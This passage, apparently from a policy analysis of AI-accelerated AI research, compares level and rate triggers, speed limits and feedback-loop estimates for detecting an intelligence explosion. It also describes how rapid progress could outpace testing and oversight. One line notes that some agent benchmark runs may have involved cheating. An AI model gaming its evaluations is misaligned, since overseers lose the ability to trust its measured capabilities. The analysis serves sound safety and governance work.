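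Later evidence from Anthropic supports this objection. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, found that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which mostly assisted researchers who remained in control. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Outsiders cannot fully check these findings because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

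Davidson's threshold of a tripling counts only software progress, so an overall acceleration of 1.9 times may be closer to it than it sounds. In 2023 he guessed that software accounted for about half of all AI progress. If that was still true before October 2025, and progress from computing power kept its old pace, software progress must have sped up about 2.8 times to produce the overall figure (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.9). This calculation is rough, and Davidson's baseline is 2020–23, but it suggests that a company could come close to a tripling while its researchers still direct the work.

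This counts against replacing Davidson's test with one that asks for whole research projects, but it doesn't refute the test itself. A model could fail the harder test and still make its users much faster. Anthropic's systems were already doing some of its R&D work on their own by August 2026, so its latest models might have passed a test of ten basic tasks. Companies can avoid many false alarms by testing for complete autonomy, but they lose most of the assurance that a model's failure should give them.

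### Many copies of a weaker model

A company can also run many copies of a model at once. In his talk, Davidson estimated that the chips used to train an advanced model could run it 40 million times a second, with each run producing roughly one word. If the model needed a thousand runs to match one second of a researcher's work, the chips would do the work of 40,000 researchers, compared with the hundreds at a typical AI company at the time. He assumed a model that could do every part of the research, so a weaker model would add less.

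Running more copies of a model helps with tasks that it occasionally solves, if someone can recognise the success, but not with tasks that it always fails. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 30 independent attempts. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives some idea of the possible gain. When METR took the best result that any model had achieved on each task, the combined time horizon was about 10 hours, nearly four times that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone. METR warned that this figure was biased upward, because the method picks the luckiest runs after the fact and may include runs that involved cheating.

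Computing power limits how much a company can gain by running many copies of a model. If each attempt to improve a training method needs its own training run, the copies and the training runs compete for chips. Copies are more useful for work that takes little computing power to check, such as improving prompts and scaffolds or writing code that makes a model run faster. Testers can allow for this by giving the model dozens of attempts at each task and counting the task as done if the model can pick out a successful one. Weaker models would then pass, and the trigger would fire even earlier.

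## The case for triggering on observed acceleration

A level trigger works only if testers choose tasks that represent real research and manage to elicit nearly all of a model's ability. A rate trigger needs neither, because it depends on how fast research is progressing, whichever abilities are behind it. Its supporters also regard speed as the main hazard, since a company that makes an advance in one year instead of ten may not be able to test the systems along the way and fix what goes wrong.

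### How speed defeats safeguards

Davidson's 2025 note describes how fast progress could undermine a company's safety policy. The company might not test often enough. If it tests every six months and progress triples in speed, it makes 18 months' worth of progress between tests. Outside reviewers might not keep up with its decisions. Staff would have less time to explore each new model and so would be more likely to miss a danger that no test covers. Employees who saw the company ignoring its policy might not have time to speak up.

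Ord adds that self-improvement would speed up capabilities relative to safety research, a company's deliberation, and society's ability to respond. It could also make each new model a bigger jump from the last, so society never gets to learn from the harm that moderately capable systems do.

Making law takes even longer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Chan and colleagues say that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up, so governments should prepare them in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. A rate trigger could supply that evidence, but it would fire too late for a government that had not begun to prepare.

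Fast software progress could also push companies into a race. Companies now have to wait for new chips or investment, and each can roughly judge a rival's progress from its stock of chips. Davidson argues that both restraints would weaken if software alone could drive very rapid progress, because a company could no longer rule out that a rival was rapidly pulling ahead.

### Counting results instead of abilities

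A rate trigger can be set without knowing which AI ability matters. AI might speed up research by writing code, picking better ideas or running in thousands of copies, and in each case progress gets faster. A rate trigger could catch the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic, but a test of full autonomy could miss it because people still directed the research.

An impressive system that does not speed up AI progress also will not set off a rate trigger. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that success on benchmarks does not always raise productivity in real work. They also note that GPT-6, one of the strongest models of 2026, fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced staff can complete in hours or days. A company with a level trigger might pause over such a model and lose months unnecessarily. The drawback of a rate trigger is that it fires only after some acceleration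 has already happened.

### Davidson's alarm at twice the old pace

Davidson's danger threshold is triple the 2020–23 pace. At that rate, a company that used to halve its training compute requirements every year would cut them eightfold in a year. He compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, OpenAI's next generation of models, in one year with no extra computing power. He thinks this comparison understates the danger because the starting system could already do most AI research. Prompts, scaffolds and running costs would also improve three times faster, and the pace might soon rise well beyond triple.

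An alarm has to go off before the danger arrives, so Davidson sets it at twice the old pace, or three years' worth of progress in 18 months. For the company that used to halve its requirements every year, this means three halvings, or an eightfold cut, in 18 months instead of 36. At three times the old pace, the same cut would take 12 months.

The window is long because luck can look like acceleration over a short one. Suppose one lucky discovery is worth six months of ordinary progress. Over a six-month window, it doubles the measured pace. Over 18 months, it brings the total to two years' worth of progress, which is only a third faster than usual. It would take three such discoveries within 18 months to double the pace and set off the trigger.

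Direct evidence that AI is causing the acceleration also rules out luck, so Davidson accepts the six-month window when a company has it. For the same company, this means one halving in six months. Both versions require progress at twice the old pace, and the company needs less evidence of one kind when it has more of the other.

Davidson expects the cause of an acceleration to be fairly obvious to people inside the company, and would use staff surveys and controlled trials to settle doubts and inform outsiders. If the cause is unclear, he would still have the company pause, at least temporarily, while it finds out whether AI is responsible and whether the pace will fall back. He also thinks many of the same protections may be necessary if the pace is rising for some other reason.

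METR's figures for Anthropic allow a rough test of the rule. By the previous section's rough calculation, Anthropic's software progress has been about 2.8 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before. Twelve months at that speed plus the six months before it add up to 3.3 years' worth of progress (2.8 + 0.5), enough to set off the alarm. But at the bottom of METR's range for overall progress, software progress would only have doubled in speed, and the total of 2.5 years' worth would not set off the alarm. The test also assumes that the pace before October 2025 was no faster than in 2020–23.

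### Speed limits

A speed limit caps how much capabilities may improve within a given period. Davidson proposes that each company work out how fast it can safely advance under its current procedures, publish that speed, and commit not to exceed it. The limit could rise as the procedures improve. In 2023 he had no firm view on the right number, but he told Anthropic's staff that no company was ready for progress at ten times the usual pace.

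The laboratory from the first section, whose pace doubles to 30 points a year at month 24, shows how a limit differs from an alarm. Its rate trigger fires at month 36, when its score is 160. If it also had a speed limit of 20 points in any twelve months, it would reach that limit at month 28 with a score of 140. It would then have to slow down, and its score at month 36 could be at most 150. The rate trigger would never fire, because the twelve-month gain would never exceed 20 points.

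An alarm calls for a response once progress has sped up and AI is plausibly the cause. A speed limit applies all the time, whatever the cause of fast progress. Setting the limit requires knowing how fast is safe, which is harder to measure than the past rate of progress needed for an alarm. Davidson wants a company to have several protections, including a speed limit, before it continues past an alarm, though he gives the limit lower priority than outside oversight and security against theft.

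Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, propose that governments could limit how much capabilities increase in a given time, as one of several conditions on further development. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that major developers could agree to hold the growth of the most advanced AI to "a certain rate per year." Neither proposal gives a figure. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, supports choosing the speed of AI development over halting it, but complains that nobody knows how to do this.

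Some more detailed proposals control the inputs to research instead. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests, for example, that companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving customers and 25% on safety work that they publish. The government would measure capabilities, perhaps with the ECI, and adjust these shares in response. Another option in the paper is to let companies use a model for AI research only after it is about nine months old.

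Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait. According to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop the next one, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The wait does not cap how much better the next model can be, although press reports call it a "speed limit." If the wait were the only constraint, 14 days would allow about 26 rounds of improvement a year, and 90 days would allow four.

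*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) recommends that regulators consider slowing gains in AI efficiency before gains in capability. It defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as the research output that AI gets from each unit of computing power on those tasks. In its model, an explosion is impossible if each doubling of cumulative research effort yields at most one doubling of efficiency, however fast capability improves. But the model leaves out AI with better research judgement than any human, which could speed up progress without any gain in efficiency.

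Davidson allows a company to break its limit if it would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. He also allows it to adopt a new policy with a higher limit. The first exception weakens the limit most when competition is most intense. He could reply that a published limit reduces the fear driving the race, because rivals and the public can see the company has promised not to surge ahead.

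### Assumptions behind the case

Davidson's alarm is useful only if some time passes between a doubling and a tripling of the pace of progress. In 2023 he expected such a gap, arguing in the slides for his talk *AI accelerating AI progress* that if one model can fully automate AI research, the model before it will probably have already sped up progress significantly. Automation has so far been fairly gradual. AI's share of Anthropic's code, for instance, rose over a period of 16 months.

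The last steps could be quicker. The median estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* is that full automation would bring an eightfold jump in the pace of progress. If that came in one step, the pace would pass two and three times its earlier level at once. Even a smooth acceleration could leave little time. Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation each doubling of software quality might take only 76% as long as the one before, starting from 4.5 months. At that rate, the pace would double after nine or ten months and triple about three months later. Their calculation ignores shortages of computing power and data, which would slow this down.

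Davidson relies instead on his test of research tasks to detect a sudden acceleration. But he expects acceleration to start gradually, which implies that the alarm would go off while people still do part of the research, before the fastest phase begins.

The alarm also needs a reliable baseline, but *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that estimates of past efficiency progress vary by a factor of ten across sources. Davidson's yearly halving is only an example, and his slides put the gain from better algorithms at about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, three years of progress would be a nearly sixteenfold cut, and a company that kept the eightfold threshold would sound the alarm when progress was only one and a half times as fast as before.

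Chan and colleagues cite newer work suggesting that software improvements now double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. That is a sixteenfold gain in 18 months, which would be fast enough to trigger Davidson's alarm on either baseline. The pace may really have doubled, or the studies may have measured different things.

Davidson's rule partly avoids this problem because each company compares its present pace with its own past pace. If a company measures both periods with the same method, and the method overstates progress by the same proportion in each, the ratio between them is still right. The ratio could be wrong if the error changes over time, as it could when a company adopts a kind of training that its old method cannot capture. The company might then pause unnecessarily, but under the rule the pause would be temporary unless AI was plausibly the cause.

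Finally, the trigger depends on regular measurement. Davidson wants companies to measure software progress every two months, which gives nine readings in an 18-month window. Many companies already track how much computing power better algorithms save, but he would have them add gains from prompts, scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples). If a company measured only the savings in computing power, progress from these other sources could double in speed without activating the trigger.

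Companies may not publish these measurements or report them honestly. Chan and colleagues find that voluntary reporting is incomplete and uneven, and that existing laws either do not adequately cover companies' use of AI in their own research or do not specify what to report. They propose mandatory, standardised reports to governments and outside auditors that would include the pace of progress. They also propose public funding for independent measurement. Lifland and colleagues would let outside evaluators test companies' internal models, partly with private benchmarks that are harder to game. Without such access, only the company would know that its rate trigger had fired.

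## Whether the level at which AI progress sustains itself can be located

The ideal level trigger would fire just before AI progress began to sustain itself. Several researchers argue that this point cannot be located by measuring capability or speed, because it depends on the strength of the feedback loop, meaning how much each improvement in AI adds to the next. They try to estimate that strength directly.

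### The condition for self-sustaining progress

Most estimates start from an equation for the growth of ideas that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software. Leaving out a constant, the equation is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the efficiency of AI software and E is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra effort. Economists usually assume it is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency, A^(−β) × E^λ.

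Suppose AI takes over all the research while the number of chips stays fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises as software improves if λ is larger than β, meaning r = λ/β is above 1.

For example, let λ be 0.9 and β be 0.6, so that r is 1.5. When software efficiency doubles, the doubled workforce multiplies research output by 2^0.9, or 1.87, but new ideas also become harder to find, which divides output by 2^0.6, or 1.52. Growth is now 1.23 times as fast, and the next doubling takes 81% as long. With the exponents swapped, r is 0.67 and each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before, even though AI does all the research.

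Researchers can estimate r before AI has taken over the research. If software efficiency has been growing at a steady rate, the gains from extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Substituting A for E is less secure. The substitution holds exactly if A measures how efficiently a company can run its models. If A measures how efficiently it can train them, the substitution holds only if the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency.

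### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r in two ways. They first used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and compared the growth in papers with existing estimates of software progress. Their central estimate was above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models, but the uncertainty was large and the estimates fell on both sides of 1.

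They then used OpenAI's inputs after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Its spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models roughly tripled each year. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight in research effort, because it accounts for about that share of research spending. Research effort therefore grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than software efficiency, which puts r at about 0.96.

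Both methods miss some of the research that contributed to progress. For example, language models use residual connections, which came largely from computer vision, and OpenAI draws on academic work. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r. However, Ho and Whitfill note that ideas from outside the leading companies may be less useful because they may not work at the scale of the largest models.

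The output data are also limited. Researchers have only an average rate of software progress, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume a constant rate, although reasoning models may have sped up progress.

The equation may also fail under full automation. Jones wrote it for an economy in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year, not a thousandfold in a few years. It sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so it implies that a huge workforce would make nearly instant progress, even though experiments take time and some ideas depend on earlier ones. It also treats better AI as more researchers. A company with unlimited copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, would gain little from them, while a few systems much better than any human researcher might contribute more than the equation implies.

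### The dispute over computing power

Researchers also need chips to run experiments, and the derivation of r > 1 assumes that progress can keep speeding up without more of them. Ho and Whitfill test a milder assumption, in which extra labour can partly make up for missing chips. They multiply r by labour's share of research spending, about a third. An estimate would have to exceed about 3 to stay above 1 after this adjustment, and none of theirs does. The estimate from OpenAI's inputs falls from 0.96 to about 0.32. It stays well below 1 across their range for computing power's share, from 0.40 at a share of 59% to 0.23 at 75%.

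The adjustment is too large if AI researchers can easily replace experiments with better thinking, and too small if they can't. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, labour and computing power were substitutes, so a company could make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. When they allowed for the growing size of the most advanced models, the two became strong complements, each of little use without the other. They made this change because an experiment on a small model may not show what works on a large one. If the second result is right, a software-only explosion cannot happen whatever the value of r, because the supply of experiments limits the pace of progress.

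Software progress could still accelerate greatly before a shortage of chips limited it. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a forum essay, considers a case where labour and computing power are mild complements, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. The maximum speedup depends heavily on a parameter, ρ, which is zero in Ho and Whitfill's milder case and more negative when the two inputs are harder to substitute for each other. If both inputs have equal weight, the maximum is 2^(−1/ρ), which is 32 when ρ is −0.2, as in the essay, 4 when it is −0.5 and 2 when it is −1. The essay quotes Epoch as saying it knows of no good estimate of ρ.

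A ceiling of 2 might make a pause unnecessary, but a ceiling of 30 would not, because Davidson's danger threshold is a tripling of software progress.

The history of AI is some evidence against a very low ceiling, because the ratio of researchers to chips has changed enormously over the years and progress did not stall for lack of either. This evidence is weaker if the scarce input is experiments nearly as large as the largest training runs, because companies have never been able to afford many of those.

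Cunningham and colleagues describe another way chips could limit progress. Many algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones. In an extreme case, better algorithms would add nothing until a company had enough computing power to use them, and an automated research team would soon run out of useful improvements. But companies may have found improvements for large runs because they expected to have more chips each year. An AI told to improve itself on a fixed number of chips might look for different improvements.

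Early experiments suggest that AI agents quickly run out of easy improvements. Cunningham and colleagues cite METR's study of agents that tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap gains at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements, at an estimated labour cost of $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The study covered only one small model, and later agents may do better.

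### A reproduction number for AI research

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a number for AI research, χ × a / σ, that is similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic. If it is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away. The recursive gain, a, is how much a small gain in capability would raise research productivity if a company could make full use of it. The fraction χ is the part of this benefit that survives testing, integration and training and reaches the next system. The hardening rate, σ, is how quickly further progress gets harder as capability rises.

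Suppose that a one-point gain in capability could make research 10% more productive, that half of this benefit reaches the next system, and that research gets 4% harder with each point. The reproduction number is then 0.5 × 10 / 4 = 1.25. If slow reviews let only 30% of the benefit through, it is 0.75. A company could cross the threshold of 1 by reviewing AI-written work faster, and a level trigger would not detect this because the model and its test scores would be the same.

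Burtsev's reproduction number generalises r. If capability is the logarithm of software efficiency and AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, then a = λ, σ = β and χ = 1, so the reproduction number is λ/β, which is r. The reproduction number also applies while people still do much of the research.

Faster progress does not reliably show that the threshold has been crossed. In Burtsev's basic model, a company that hires more staff or buys more chips uses up the easy ideas faster but also gets the benefits of better AI faster. These two effects cancel in the reproduction number, which stays the same even though progress speeds up.

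A company could also cross the threshold without noticing. Each improvement has to pass through a development cycle before it helps with the next, which limits how fast the effect can grow. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the effect of an improvement would take at least 1.9 years to double. Growth this slow would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in the pace of progress.

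Burtsev simulated several cases that start from the same capability and differ only in the recursive gain, a. The first milestone represents artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across important tasks. The second represents superintelligence, meaning far better performance on the same tasks. The starting reproduction numbers follow from his formula.

| Case | Recursive gain (a) | Reproduction number at the start | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
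|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.13 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Weak self-amplification | 3 | 0.75 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

All the cases start at the same level of capability, but two start above the threshold and the others below it. In the smooth case, the reproduction number never reaches 1, but feedback still brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years. In the weak case, the number rises slightly above 1 and falls back well before AGI. In that case, a trigger set at AGI would fire only after the self-amplifying phase had ended and had helped to cut the wait for AGI almost in half.

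Burtsev set the no-feedback case so that AGI arrives in 2050, in line with expert surveys, and chose the other values to illustrate different outcomes, so these dates are not forecasts. He acknowledges that nobody has directly estimated the recursive gain, the hardening rate or the fraction that survives.

The threshold might apply to the industry as a whole rather than to any one company. Burtsev shows that improvements passing between companies can make the industry self-amplifying even when no single company is. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each passes on a further 0.4 to the other through published papers, staff moves or shared tools. The combined number is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1. A company that measured only its own feedback loop would get 0.7 and conclude that it was safely below the threshold.

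### A threshold in index points

Cunningham and colleagues connected the condition to a published capability score, the ECI. They multiply three quantities and ask whether the product exceeds 1:

- The return to research, which is r measured from past growth. They estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives 1.
- The number of ECI points that better software adds. Epoch's data imply 6.5 points each time effective computing power grows 2.7-fold, or about 4.5 points for each doubling.
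- The extra research effort that a company gets from one more ECI point. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no evidence on this, so they solve for it.

The product exceeds 1 if the last quantity is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so progress would sustain itself if each extra ECI point made research at least 15% more productive. At that rate, a 1% improvement in software adds 0.065 points, which makes research 1% more productive, and that improves software by another 1%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

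They then estimated how much speedup each point has added in practice. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time did not clearly show that AI sped up engineers, so the calculation starts from no speedup. In a survey published with the Claude Mythos Preview model, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speedup. A fourfold speedup spread evenly over 16 points is 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9% a point. Meeting the threshold would have taken more than a ninefold speedup over the same 16 points.

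At 9% a point, a 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.6%, then about 0.35%, and so on until the effect fades, for a total gain of about 2.5%. On this estimate, feedback already magnifies improvements substantially but cannot keep progress accelerating without more staff or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues call the estimate rough, and several of its inputs could change the answer. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It is also a labour speedup, while the condition concerns all research effort. If labour contributes a third of that effort and computing power stays fixed, a fourfold labour speedup raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

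Other corrections make the threshold easier to reach. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the benefit of each point has probably been growing. If staff became 1.5 times as fast over the first ten points and the rest of the fourfold gain came over the last six, the recent rate would be about 18% a point, which is above the threshold. A company could therefore cross the threshold while its long-run average was still below it.

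The assumed pace of software progress matters even more. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples each year, but they list others, and Chan and colleagues cite a doubling every 4.5 months, or about 6.3-fold a year. The table gives the threshold for each rate, with the other inputs unchanged.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
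|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 6.3-fold | 1.68 | 9% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

The figure that Chan and colleagues cite puts the threshold at almost exactly the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues observed. The tenfold estimate puts it low enough that Anthropic would already have crossed it. However, the higher estimates are more recent, and research effort has probably also grown faster lately, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of their research spending this represents.

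The threshold also depends on the ECI. Epoch AI published a new method for calculating the index on November 4, 2026, after Cunningham and colleagues had finished their calibration. If the new method stretches or shrinks the scale evenly, the 15% and the 9% will change together and the comparison between them will hold, but it will shift if the method changes the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 more than the rest of the scale.

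Companies hold most of the data that would improve the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their software efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. An easy first step would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both. Their answers would provide evidence on the dispute over bottlenecks, which public data have not settled.

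### What a measurement can establish

Better data would not remove all the uncertainty. Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless researchers assume the mathematical relationship they observed will continue to hold. The feedback could strengthen later as AI takes over more tasks, or weaken as ideas run out. He would treat a measured strength above 1 as limited evidence that an explosion is coming, and a strength below 1 as limited evidence against it. Outcomes near the threshold also depend on tiny differences, which rough measures of AI capability may miss.

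Cunningham and colleagues show how a strong feedback loop could fade. Suppose training a model has two stages that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power needed for that stage to zero, the total would fall only by half. Progress would speed up for a while, then slow down unless AI learned to improve the other stage. They call this a "growth spurt," and a company that measured its feedback loop during one could mistake it for the start of an explosion.

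Ord also considers the length of each cycle, which he calls the generation time. He describes an old thought experiment in which AI researchers keep doubling the speed of computers. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year on the faster machines, the third takes six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. This can happen only if the cycle keeps getting shorter. If training and testing a new model always takes at least some minimum time, and each cycle improves AI by the same percentage, progress eventually settles into steady exponential growth at a faster rate than before.

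He therefore suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, particularly for pretraining and reinforcement learning. A company can measure its cycle length far more easily than r, and a shorter cycle matters whichever side of the threshold the company is on. In Burtsev's model, if the reproduction number is 2, an improvement's effect can double every six months with a six-month cycle and every month with a one-month cycle.

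Progress can also be dangerous without crossing the threshold. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster and the speedup never grew, people would still face a decade's worth of progress each year. The strength of the feedback loop helps predict whether fast progress will keep accelerating, but it doesn't show whether progress is already too fast for a company's safeguards.

### Levels already passed

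AI systems have passed several levels that might once have seemed likely to mark the start of self-sustaining progress. They write most of Anthropic's code and, by the company's own count, do 26% of its R&D work. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern," which does well-defined research tasks under human direction. Yet the feedback was still too weak for progress to sustain itself, according to a calibration by Cunningham and colleagues from the same month.

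Such levels may have been poor markers because they measure AI's share of the work. Even if AI did 26% of the original work instantly, research would be at most 1.35 times as fast. AI may also do work that people would not have bothered with, such as extra analyses and internal tools, which increases its share without speeding up the next model by much.

Alternatively, the effect may be delayed. Burtsev assumes that an improvement takes about six months to lead to better research. With that delay, the research that AI did at Anthropic in August 2026 would mostly show up in model capabilities in early 2027. Anthropic's figure was only 1% in March, so little of the benefit could have reached a finished model by the autumn.

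In October, METR found that progress at Anthropic was 1.9 times as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This counts against the view that these levels had no effect, but it does not show that progress sustains itself, because progress also speeds up in Burtsev's smooth case, where the reproduction number stays below 1. The low end of METR's range, 1.5, is also well below the doubling in Anthropic's policy.

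The two explanations lead to different predictions for 2027. If the effect is delayed, Anthropic's progress should keep speeding up even if AI's share of the research stops growing. If the levels were poor markers, the pace should level off until AI takes over the work that still limits research, such as choosing which experiments get the chips.

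## How late a rate trigger fires

A company that cannot measure the strength of its feedback loop can still measure its pace of progress, but it will detect an acceleration late. Part of the delay occurs because the trigger averages progress over a window that still includes slow months after the pace has risen. The rest occurs because results are noisy, so the company needs more of them to tell faster progress from luck.

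### Averaging during a fast acceleration

The supplement to Chan and colleagues' paper describes an acceleration fast enough for averaging to matter a great deal. AI takes over all AI research at month 0, and the growth rate of software quality then rises in proportion to software quality to the power 0.39 (the λ − β of the previous section). The first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one about 76% as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into 4.5/(1 − 0.763), or 19 months. Assuming that progress was steady before month 0, the pace at month t, as a multiple of the old pace, is

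1/(1 − t/19)

The pace reaches twice its old level at month 9.5, three times at month 12.7, five times at month 15.2 and ten times at month 17.1.

The table applies several rate conditions to this scenario as an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes the company measures its software progress continuously and without error. The last column shows how many years the progress since month 0 would have taken at the old pace.

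| Condition | Fires at month | Pace at that moment | Progress since month 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year's worth in 6 months (Davidson, if AI is very likely the cause) | 12.2 | 2.8 times | 1.6 years |
| Two years' worth in 12 months (Anthropic) | 14.3 | 4.0 times | 2.2 years |
| Three years' worth in 18 months (Davidson, if AI is plausibly the cause) | 15.8 | 5.9 times | 2.8 years |
| Five times on average over 3 months (OpenAI, read loosely) | 16.5 | 7.6 times | 3.2 years |
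| At least five times throughout 3 months (OpenAI, read strictly) | 18.2 | 24 times | 5.0 years |

The first three conditions require twice the old pace and differ only in the length of the window. The actual pace doubles at month 9.5, so these conditions fire 2.7, 4.8 and 6.3 months late. Davidson sets his danger threshold at triple the old pace, which is reached at month 12.7. His six-month condition fires about two weeks before that, and his 18-month condition three months after it. A company that had just automated all its research could use the six-month window, because it would have little doubt about the cause of the speed-up.

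The Anthropic row treats all progress as software progress, although Anthropic's threshold covers AI capabilities as a whole. If software accounts for half of progress, as Davidson guessed in 2023, and the other half keeps its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. The condition would then fire at month 16.9, when software would be improving nine times as fast as before.

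Gaps between measurements add to the delay. With Davidson's two-monthly readings, an alarm could come up to two months after the company meets the condition. In this scenario, the pace could by then be four times the original under the six-month condition and almost 16 times under the 18-month condition.

Training time adds more delay if the company measures finished models, because a new model reflects research from before its training began. With a three-month training run, even the six-month condition would fire at month 15.2, when research would already be running at five times its old pace. But such a company would probably accelerate less steeply, since its AI researchers would also wait three months for each better model.

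### How far to trust the scenario

The scenario must break down by month 19, when its formula gives an infinite pace, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge is impossible. The strict reading of OpenAI's condition fires less than a month before that, so its figure of 24 times mainly shows that the condition fires too late for the model to be a reliable guide.

The date of the end point also depends on small choices, such as which doubling is assumed to take 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues base this figure on estimates of today's pace but apply it to the first doubling after automation, when the pace is already rising. This implies that software quality was doubling every 5.1 months before month 0, if progress was steady. If it was instead doubling every 4.5 months before automation, the end point moves to month 16.6, and Davidson's 18-month condition fires at month 14.3 with the pace at 6.9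 times.

The exponent of 0.39 is much less certain. It comes from the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI. The 90% credible intervals for r in those fields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last lies entirely above 1. The average λ is 1.40, above the maximum of 1 that economists usually assume. If λ is 1 and r is unchanged, the exponent falls to 0.28. The pace then doubles at month 13, and the 18-month condition fires at month 20, when the pace is 4.2 times its starting level.

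Chan and colleagues give another reason to expect a slower acceleration. Past estimates of r come from years when computing power was growing quickly, and some of the gains they credit to software may have depended on the extra chips. But most of these estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including them would raise r.

The scenario also starts at the old pace, with no jump at full automation. A jump makes the alarm come sooner, but the company still makes a lot of progress first. If the pace jumps to k times its old level and stays there, Davidson's 18-month condition fires after 18/(k − 1) months. That is nine months for a tripling and 2.6 months for an eightfold jump, the median estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* In either case, the company has by then made 18 months' worth of progress beyond what the old pace would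 have given it. The six-month condition allows only six months' worth of extra progress and fires 26 days after an eightfold jump.

After a jump, the extra progress made before the trigger fires equals the length of the window multiplied by one less than the required multiple. A company could therefore decide how much unexpected progress its safeguards can withstand and then choose the window to match. The extra progress is somewhat larger if the acceleration is gradual and begins before the window does.

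### Whether OpenAI's condition lets three years through

The forum essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* claims that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before OpenAI's lagging indicator fires. OpenAI requires the model to sustain five times the 2024 pace "for several months." The essay takes "several" to mean six and supposes that the pace jumps fivefold and stays there.

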